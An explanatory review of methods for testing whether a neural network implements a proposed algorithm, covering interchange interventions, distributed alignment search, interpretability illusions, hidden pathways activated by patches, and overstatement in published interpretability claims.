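The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every allowed intervention I,

τ(state of the network on x under ω(I)) = state of the algorithm on x under I

A researcher can set a variable in the algorithm and read off the result, or make the matching change in the network and then translate its state. The two results must agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) reverses the direction of the second map, so that it goes from the network to the algorithm, but imposes the same kind of requirement. In its basic version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap or have to include every neuron.

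Suppose the three-number network has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₃, and outputs h₁ + h₂. The proposed algorithm computes S = x₁ + x₂ and outputs S + x₃. Then τ reads S from h₁, and ω turns "set S to 9" into "set h₁ to 9".

### Interchange interventions

Most tests set a variable to the value it takes on some other input. This is called an interchange intervention. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, it works as follows:

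1. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, where S would normally be 3 and the output 6, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base, with h₁ replaced by its value on the source.
4. Check whether the network outputs 12.

This test applies ordinary activation patching to the network, but it also requires the output to change to a particular predicted value, not just by a large amount.

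One successful swap is weak evidence for the proposed algorithm, because a different algorithm can produce the same output. If h₁ actually held x₂ + x₃, and the other unit held x₁, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the proposed algorithm still predicts 12, but this other network would output 16.

Swaps can also expose an algorithm that is right about every ordinary input. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

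Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

Geiger and colleagues present, as an abstraction of this network, an algorithm that checks which number is larger and outputs that number. This algorithm seems to fail the test. Suppose the result of the check is matched with Y₁ and Y₂ together, the base is (1, 2) and the source is (6, 1). The source's first number is larger, so after the swap the algorithm outputs the base's first number, 1. In the network, the swap sets Y₁ to 5 and Y₂ to 0, so the output is ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4. An algorithm that computes the gap between the two numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result would correctly predict 4.

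### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A perfect score over all possible swaps is good evidence for the proposed match between variables and neurons, but a high but imperfect score may not be.

The small network that computes "x₁ or x₂" has hidden units that copy the two inputs. Suppose the algorithm's one variable is "at least one input is on", and a researcher wrongly matches it with h₁, which holds only x₁. After a swap, the network outputs "source's x₁ or base's x₂", whereas the predicted output is "source's x₁ or source's x₂". These differ only when the source's x₁ is 0 and the two x₂ values differ. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that happens in a quarter of swaps, so the wrong match scores 75%. If each input is 1 nine times in ten, it scores 98.2%.

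The score also depends only on the final output. Suppose another algorithm counts how many inputs are on, then outputs 1 if the count is at least 1. If we match the count with the activation ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), every swap gives the predicted output and the score is 100%. But this activation is 0 whether the count is 1 or 2, so no map τ could recover the count from it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the algorithm isn't an abstraction under that match.

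Sampling error is a smaller problem, and more swaps will reduce it. By the simplest formula that Asiaee gives, about 18,400 randomly drawn swaps are enough for 95% confidence that the measured score is within one percentage point of the true average. The researcher has to fix the number of swaps in advance, because stopping when the score looks good would invalidate that confidence level.

### Learning which direction to swap

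A network may not keep S in a neuron of its own. Suppose the hidden units of the three-number network are

u = 0.8S + 0.6x₃

v = −0.6S + 0.8x₃

and the output is 1.4u + 0.2v, which always equals S + x₃. For the base (1, 2, 3), u is 4.2 and v is 0.6. For the source (4, 5, 6), u is 10.8 and v is −0.6. Swapping u alone gives an output of 15.24, and swapping v alone gives 5.76. Neither is 12, although the network does hold S, as the combination 0.8u − 0.6v. If we set that combination to 9 and leave x₃ at 3, u becomes 9, v becomes −3, and the output is 12.

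Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. The researcher first decides how many dimensions each variable may take up. The software then starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations and repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the activations from the base and source runs into new coordinates.
2. Replace the coordinates reserved for S in the base run with those from the source run.
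3. Rotate back and let the rest of the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed during the search. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search didn't use. The search learns only from the final outputs, so it can find a rotation that produces the predicted answers even if the network doesn't carry out the proposed algorithm.

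Causal scrubbing, a related test, replaces activations with values that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if h₁ depends only on S, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their values from randomly chosen inputs.

### Three algorithms and three kinds of map

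Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested how much the result depends on the kind of map. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on a comparison task. Each input consists of four items, and the right answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The network was right more than 99% of the time. They proposed three algorithms:

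- Compare each pair, then compare the two results.
- Compare the first pair, then work out the answer in one step.
- Copy the first item, then work out the answer in one step.

For each algorithm, they tried swapping individual neurons, directions found by distributed alignment search (a linear map), and coordinates computed by a separate, reversible neural network (a nonlinear map). They trained the linear and nonlinear maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others.

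With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with the nonlinear map they scored almost perfectly in every layer. The lower scores therefore don't show that the network has stopped keeping the comparisons separate by the third layer. The algorithm that copies the first item scored about 50%, no better than guessing, with all three kinds of map.

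The most flexible nonlinear map still scored more than 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs when the network was untrained and had random weights.

### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that they could appear one after another in a list, as all finite texts could.
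- No two inputs put any layer in the same state.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible answer, without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose new values come from actual runs, including runs that already include swaps. These are the swaps researchers normally use.

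The proof relies on there being uncountably many lists of real numbers, while ordinary inputs put a layer into only countably many states. We can therefore choose new coordinates such that each one alone identifies the layer's whole state, and so the input that produced it. We reserve one of these coordinates for S. In the three-number example, swapping its value from (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives a mixture of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, so we can choose which network state the mixture represents. We choose an unused state that makes the network output 12. The third condition guarantees that one exists, and since slightly different states also give 12, there are enough for every swap that needs that output.

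The map then gives the correct prediction by working like a lookup table. The network contributes only a state that leads to 12 and never has to compute S.

The conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition. But the small network fails it at the layer that consists only of the activation ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), which is 0 on three of the four inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to that layer.

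The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it, which explains why the algorithm that copies the first item scored poorly. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored more than 99% on those swaps, which suggests that it had memorised them. When they trained it on 1.28 million swaps, it scored no higher than 55%, even on the training set.

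### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task from the patching experiments, in which the model has to output the name of the person who received the gift. The proposed algorithm uses one variable, whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and outputs the other person's name. They swapped half of the dimensions in a middle layer.

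Only the two largest models learned the task, but untrained models of every size scored 100% with a nonlinear map. A repeat of the test used five versions of the largest model, each initialised differently, and the map succeeded in most cases but failed to match one version.

These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A network that can't do a task can still pass a test of how it does it, because the test normally swaps states between different inputs, and a flexible map can send each mixture to a state that happens to give the right answer. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, because the map is reversible, so the network would still give its usual wrong answer. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its score on swaps, as Sutter and colleagues do, therefore exposes the problem. This comparison doesn't help with a trained network,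 which gets the ordinary answers right whichever algorithm it uses.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass the test even when the maps are very restricted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They wrote down two algorithms for this task and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

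They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting their units as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer units available for each gate. The decline stopped at about four gates.

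The test can still rule out formulas. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for the task, and only four had a perfect match. Some of the differences between those four are superficial. One formula combines "at least one is on" with "not both", while another combines "neither is on" with "both". These are the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 reversed, and they match the same neurons. Other differences are harder to dismiss. Either of two neurons could hold "at least one is on", and two of the formulas include an extra step.

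Méloux and colleagues accept that whether an explanation is unique may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour. Uniqueness matters much more for a claim that a particular neuron holds a particular variable. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Restricting the maps and changing the inputs

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, and some evidence suggests that this works. In the largest Pythia model, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The linear map's score therefore gives some information about what the model has learned.

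Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. But a linear map may also reject an algorithm that the network does carry out, if the network stores a variable in a nonlinear form.

Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues repeated the name task, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The nonlinear map failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also did reasonably well. This is the best evidence that the test can distinguish a real mechanism from a lookup table, though it comes from one layer of one model.

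The new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs. In the comparison task, the test items were new but came from the same random process as the training items, and the untrained network still scored more than 80%. A researcher should therefore hold back something the map could have memorised, such as names, and run the same search on an untrained network for comparison.

Neither reply does much to address the results of Méloux and colleagues. Their maps were already simple, since each variable was assigned to particular neurons, and the researchers could test every combination of the inputs 0 and 1. These swaps couldn't distinguish between the explanations that remained. Linear maps can have a further problem, because a swap may succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

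More information about the network's internal states might distinguish between some of the remaining candidates. Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

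They then compared networks by how well a linear transformation could convert one network's internal states into another's. Their measure is close to 1 if a network resembles other networks as much as it resembles altered versions of itself, and close to 0 if it doesn't. Networks that used the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

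This can show that two networks probably work in different ways, even when both always give the right answer, but it doesn't show what either network does. It also assumes that linear similarity is the right comparison, so part of the problem with linear maps applies here too. Sun and Toneva regard agreement with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network carries it out.

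Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will. Similarly, a set of swaps identifies a group of explanations that those swaps can't distinguish, and a new kind of intervention may divide the group further.

If the three-number network passes, changing the part matched with S changes the output as the algorithm predicts for the inputs and swaps tested, and a linear map was enough to find that part. Other algorithms might have passed too, and S might also be stored elsewhere in the network.

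## Interventions that succeed by a route the network does not normally use

When a swap produces the predicted answer, we know that the network can get from the altered state to that answer, but it may reach the answer differently on ordinary inputs. An intervention often puts a layer into an off-distribution state, a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces. Later layers may then perform computations that ordinary inputs never trigger.

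### A patch through an unused unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, construct a simple case with three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output always equals its input x, which passes through h₃. h₁ also holds x but does not affect the output. h₂ could affect the output but is 0 on every input, so it is called dormant.

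Suppose a researcher patches a direction instead of a single unit:

new state = old state + (p_source − p_base) × v

Here v is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. To get p, we multiply each activation by the matching number in v and add the products. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v be (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which weights h₁ and h₂ equally. Then p is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source, and the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input.

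Neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes anything to the output, even though v appears to carry the input there. The patch works because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and v converts that difference into a change in h₂. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the name task. Some attention heads record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. It converts 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it, that would make the model choose the wrong name:

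| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of it that later layers don't use. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the part of the residual-stream direction that the main name-moving heads don't take as input reduces that direction's effect only a little.

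They expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common. An MLP between two communicating components reads a residual stream that already contains their signal, so its activations will vary with that signal. Its output weights can usually also write in the direction that the later component reads. Both can be true of an MLP that has learned nothing about the task. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

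### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but deny that it is an illusion. They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation will usually have an ignored part. They therefore object to testing a representation by removing that part, and use the three-unit network to show that this test rejects h₃, the unit that carries the signal.

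In that network, the output reads only the combination 2h₂ + h₃. If we remove the ignored part of the direction (0, 0, 1), we are left with (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter list of numbers gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, the software that Makelov and colleagues used rescales the list so that its squares again add up to 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but working through the sum shows that it removes the loss entirely:

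| Direction | Output after full patch | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

So their counterexample fails against the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it. But the rescaled test also passes the misleading direction, so it is useless in this network. The network has only one output, so whatever remains of a direction after removing the part that doesn't affect the output must point along the one direction that does. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

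Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. They see a patch that changes 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets more than 90% right, as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that a patch of this strength matters, because several components often share a signal and three such patches together would change the answer.

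Swapping the whole MLP layer, which keeps its activations in a natural combination, did not push the answer towards the other name. This is the best evidence that the MLP isn't normally involved, and it doesn't depend on the disputed test. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two signals that cancel, but the result with random weights shows that a learned pair of signals isn't needed as an explanation. They also admit that in a rotated set of coordinates the misleading direction in the three-unit network would take the place of h₃, so their case assumes that the boundaries between components such as heads and MLPs are meaningful.

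The two sides held fairly similar views. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions produce unnatural states. They tested three common methods on Llama language models: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that describes them with a few active features), and a version of distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

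An intervention that combines coordinates from different natural states can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem. Replacing correlated inputs one at a time causes the same problem, because it creates combinations that never occur.

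An unnatural state isn't necessarily a problem. In the three-unit network, changing h₁ alone creates a state that no input produces but doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless for most claims about the later computation. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

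Their example is a network that receives four activations and computes

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It answers "A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and "B" otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
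|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch succeeds on both B states. On one it works through u₃, which no natural state activates, and on the other through u₁, which natural A states also activate. Both patched states are 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so we can't use this distance to identify which success is misleading.

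To remedy this, Grant and colleagues propose keeping altered states close to natural ones while searching for a direction. If a swap is meant to produce a state in which one variable equals 3 and another equals 7, they average natural states with those values and penalise directions that put the altered state far from that average. In a language model with about 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a modified penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found with it worked better on classes the search hadn't used.

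But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for recognising the harmful kind. They also say that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Choosing the right natural states to average is only possible if the proposed algorithm specifies which variables each state contains.

### Planting pathways to get the right answer

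Such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network are misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to language models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

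Each planted unit reads the input z to an MLP layer some way after the patch and computes

a = ReLU(u · z − b)

Here u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · z on any prompt in the benchmark. Suppose that largest value is 4 and b is 4.2. The unit then outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt, so the model behaves exactly as before. A patch that pushes u · z to 5 makes the unit output 0.8, which activates the pathway.

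Each configuration has 24 such units. Half of them respond when a patch goes too far in a direction that varies a lot naturally, and the other half respond to directions that hardly vary. Liu and Chen connected the units to the rest of the model in four ways:

- The new units affect the output scores directly.
- They feed into one existing neuron.
- They feed into 64 existing neurons.
- They feed into 128 existing neurons, with each neuron held within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

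The researchers run each intervention twice, once with the pathways switched on and once with them switched off. If it produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on, they label it a wrong-mechanism success. They use a looser label, "pathway-dominated", when the pathways supply more than half of the final margin between the two answers. For example, an intervention with a margin of 2 with the pathways on and 0.5 with them off is pathway-dominated, but it isn't a wrong-mechanism success because the answer is the same in both runs.

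### Distance at the patch

An obvious way to detect a wrong-mechanism success is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural states. Liu and Chen judged this and other methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A method that scores below 0.5 tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

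On the gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all four models and all four kinds of pathway. The misleading successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small patch can trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. Reversing the scores wouldn't give a reliable test either, because the same measures scored between 0.47 and 0.62 on the "is" or "are" task in the Pythia models.

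The measures were better at finding pathway-dominated interventions among all interventions than among successful ones alone. But a researcher interpreting a successful intervention needs to distinguish it from other successful ones.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens after the patch:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
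2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin.
3. Run it again, but clamp every later neuron to its natural range for that answer, one layer at a time.
4. Divide the margin lost by the typical margin on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

If the margin falls from 3 to 0.5 and the typical margin is 2.5, the result is 1. The example from Grant and colleagues shows why this can work where distance fails. In natural A states, u₃ is always 0, so clamping sets it to 0 in the first patched state. This removes that state's whole score, and the answer is no longer A. In the second patched state, every unit is already within its natural A range, so clamping changes nothing.

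These are the AUROCs for the gender task in Pythia-6.9B:

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units acting directly | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Through one existing neuron | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Through 64 existing neurons | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Through 128 neurons, each within its range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Across all models and both tasks, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the first three kinds of pathway. A measure based only on how unusual the later activations looked scored between 0.57 and 0.94, so it helps to test whether the answer depends on those activations.

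Those results are less impressive than they look, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. The first three kinds of pathway push individual units outside their natural range, which clamping corrects. For the new units, clamping is almost the same operation as switching the pathway off, which is how the researchers produced the labels. The averages also weight all configurations equally, regardless of how many misleading successes each contains. Pooling all the interventions lowers the scores for GPT-2 on the gender task from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77.

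The fourth kind of pathway is the hardest for the test. Clamping each neuron separately scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A second version first projects each later layer's activations onto a flat approximation to 30 similar natural states, which can remove unusual combinations of values as well as unusual individual values. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models, and to 0.85 on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. On the gender task it scored only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2, so no version of the test is reliable for these pathways.

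### Searching for a direction

Misleading successes become much more common when software searches for an intervention that works. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways. For the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On the "is" or "are" task, the share ranged from under 8% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen.

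They then barred the search from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which the layer's natural states vary most. On the gender task in GPT-2, the search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated. Because the search rewards only the right answer, it can settle on an unnatural route if that route is easier to use.

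Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted routes easy to use, setting their strength so that going one standard deviation past the natural range would typically shift the margin by about 3. These percentages therefore show what a search can do when such routes exist, but not how often they exist in ordinary models.

In GPT-2, penalising the search for producing unnatural activity in later layers made pathway-dominated successes much less common. On the gender task, their share of all successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, the restricted search had fewer successes, but 92–100% of them were still pathway-dominated.

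### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models and counted the successes in which clamping removed more than one typical margin. For ordinary patches, average differences and unrestricted searches, these were at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded the main direction of natural variation succeeded 2,232 times, and clamping never removed more than one typical margin. The genuine signal probably extends beyond that one direction.

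Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of 154 successes met the threshold when the researchers barred the search from the main direction, and 47 of 155 did when they barred it from the top four. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from patches at the final token of the prompt, after layer 20. They depended on neurons that are normally active but that the patch drove beyond their usual range.

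Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody planted a pathway, so no label exists to confirm them. Later layers may also react to the clamping, which could exaggerate the loss. Ordinary full patches at the same place produced no such cases, and unrestricted searches produced two among 808 successes. The evidence is therefore a reason to doubt a particular kind of search in this model, but not patching in general.

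The low figures elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways this test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to interventions known to succeed by the wrong mechanism, they detected 80% to 94% of those that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a route through attention or an earlier token.

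### Control and mechanism

For some purposes the route doesn't matter. Makelov and colleagues give the example of editing a fact, where the goal is to change the network. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated the edits made by ROME, which inserts a false answer into a chosen layer, with interventions along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the two had similar effects. When the researchers removed the part of each direction that later layers ignore, the edits' success score fell below 0.001 on a scale where complete success is 1. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed in a layer whether or not tracing locates the fact there. The edit can create a new route through the layer, so its success is evidence that changing the layer can control the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there.

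Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They ask for comparisons with other methods and checks for side effects when a claim is about control, and for tests of alternative pathways when it is about mechanism. Clamping the later layers is one such test. Patching the whole component is another, and it takes little extra work. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no signal at a given token can bypass it.

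A claim of control needs tests in varied contexts too, because a hidden pathway may change the answer only in some of them. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third answer, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a separate signal from the context. On natural inputs, the network answers C only when that signal exceeds 1.25. After the patch activates u₃, the network answers C whenever the signal exceeds 0.75. If every test used a signal below 0.75, the patch would appear to change the answer from B to A reliably, and the researcher would miss that it sometimes produces C.

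## How well published claims match their evidence

A researcher who has shown that an intervention controls a network's answer may overstate the result by claiming that it reveals how the network works. In 2026, two groups examined published papers for this kind of problem. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, and Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions the claims need. Both groups start from the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question asked.

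### The evidence about refusal

The earlier refusal example from Joshi and colleagues shows how the estimand changes with the question. Suppose a language model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 and complies with 40.

A researcher first trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a refusal if the total is high enough. If it is correct on 92 of 100 requests that were not in its training data, the researcher can say that a probe can decode refusal from this layer with 92% accuracy on similar requests.

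A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. An earlier layer might detect a dangerous topic and pass the signal both to the probed layer and, by a separate route, to the components that produce the refusal. Overwriting the probed layer would then not change the refusal. The probe may also have learned a different concept. If all the refused requests in its training data mention weapons, a probe that detects weapons would do just as well.

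Next, the researcher overwrites the layer's activations, h, with their average over refused requests, h̃, and the model refuses 80 of the 100. The estimand is now

refusal rate under do(h = h̃) − ordinary refusal rate

The researcher can say that this replacement raises refusal by 20 percentage points on these requests, but not that the layer is the only place where an intervention would work.

The average also does not show what happened on each request. Perhaps 20 of the 40 compliant answers became refusals, or perhaps 30 did while 10 refusals became compliant answers. A counterfactual claim is about one request: the model complied with it, but would have refused if the layer had held h̃. Evidence for that claim does not show how the same change would affect the other 99 requests.

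### Wording and method

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026, and placed the method and the wording of each claim on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, inspecting attention weights | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, ablation | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
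| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's level minus the method's level, or zero if the method's level is higher. If a paper uses a probe (level 1) and reports that the model "encodes" sentiment (level 3), the gap is 2.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. Readers could therefore take 53.5% of the claims (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%) to mean more than the method supports. This rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers that search for circuits and 35% in applied papers.

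These figures depend heavily on how the researchers coded a few common words. They put "encodes" at level 3 because people commonly read it as a claim about mechanism, but they acknowledge that specialists often mean only that a probe can decode the information. Their own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. On that reading, the gap in the sentiment example is 0 instead of 2. When they stopped counting the gap in 12 claims where it rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the overall rate fell to 47.0%. They ignored hedging when assigning levels, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

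"The circuit" is also an awkward case because it suggests that no other circuit would do. The searches of small networks described earlier show that this is often false. Even a counterfactual about one prompt wouldn't establish uniqueness, and Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that existence and uniqueness claims don't differ in level. The scale also misses some overstatements. If a team patches 50 short English prompts and claims a causal effect on all prompts, the method and the wording are both at level 2, so the gap is zero.

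Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of codes under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the method's level and 0.56 for the wording's level, which was below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. All seven models gave the same level to the wording of 34.4% of the claims.

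The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. With the fixed prompt, Opus 4.5 marked a gap in 41.9% of the claims, compared with 53.5% in the main coding. Joshi and colleagues regard a range of 47% to 54% as robust, but that seems much too narrow when changing the annotator can move the figure by 30 percentage points. People wrote the definitions and judged about 25 of the claims, but nobody coded the whole set by hand.

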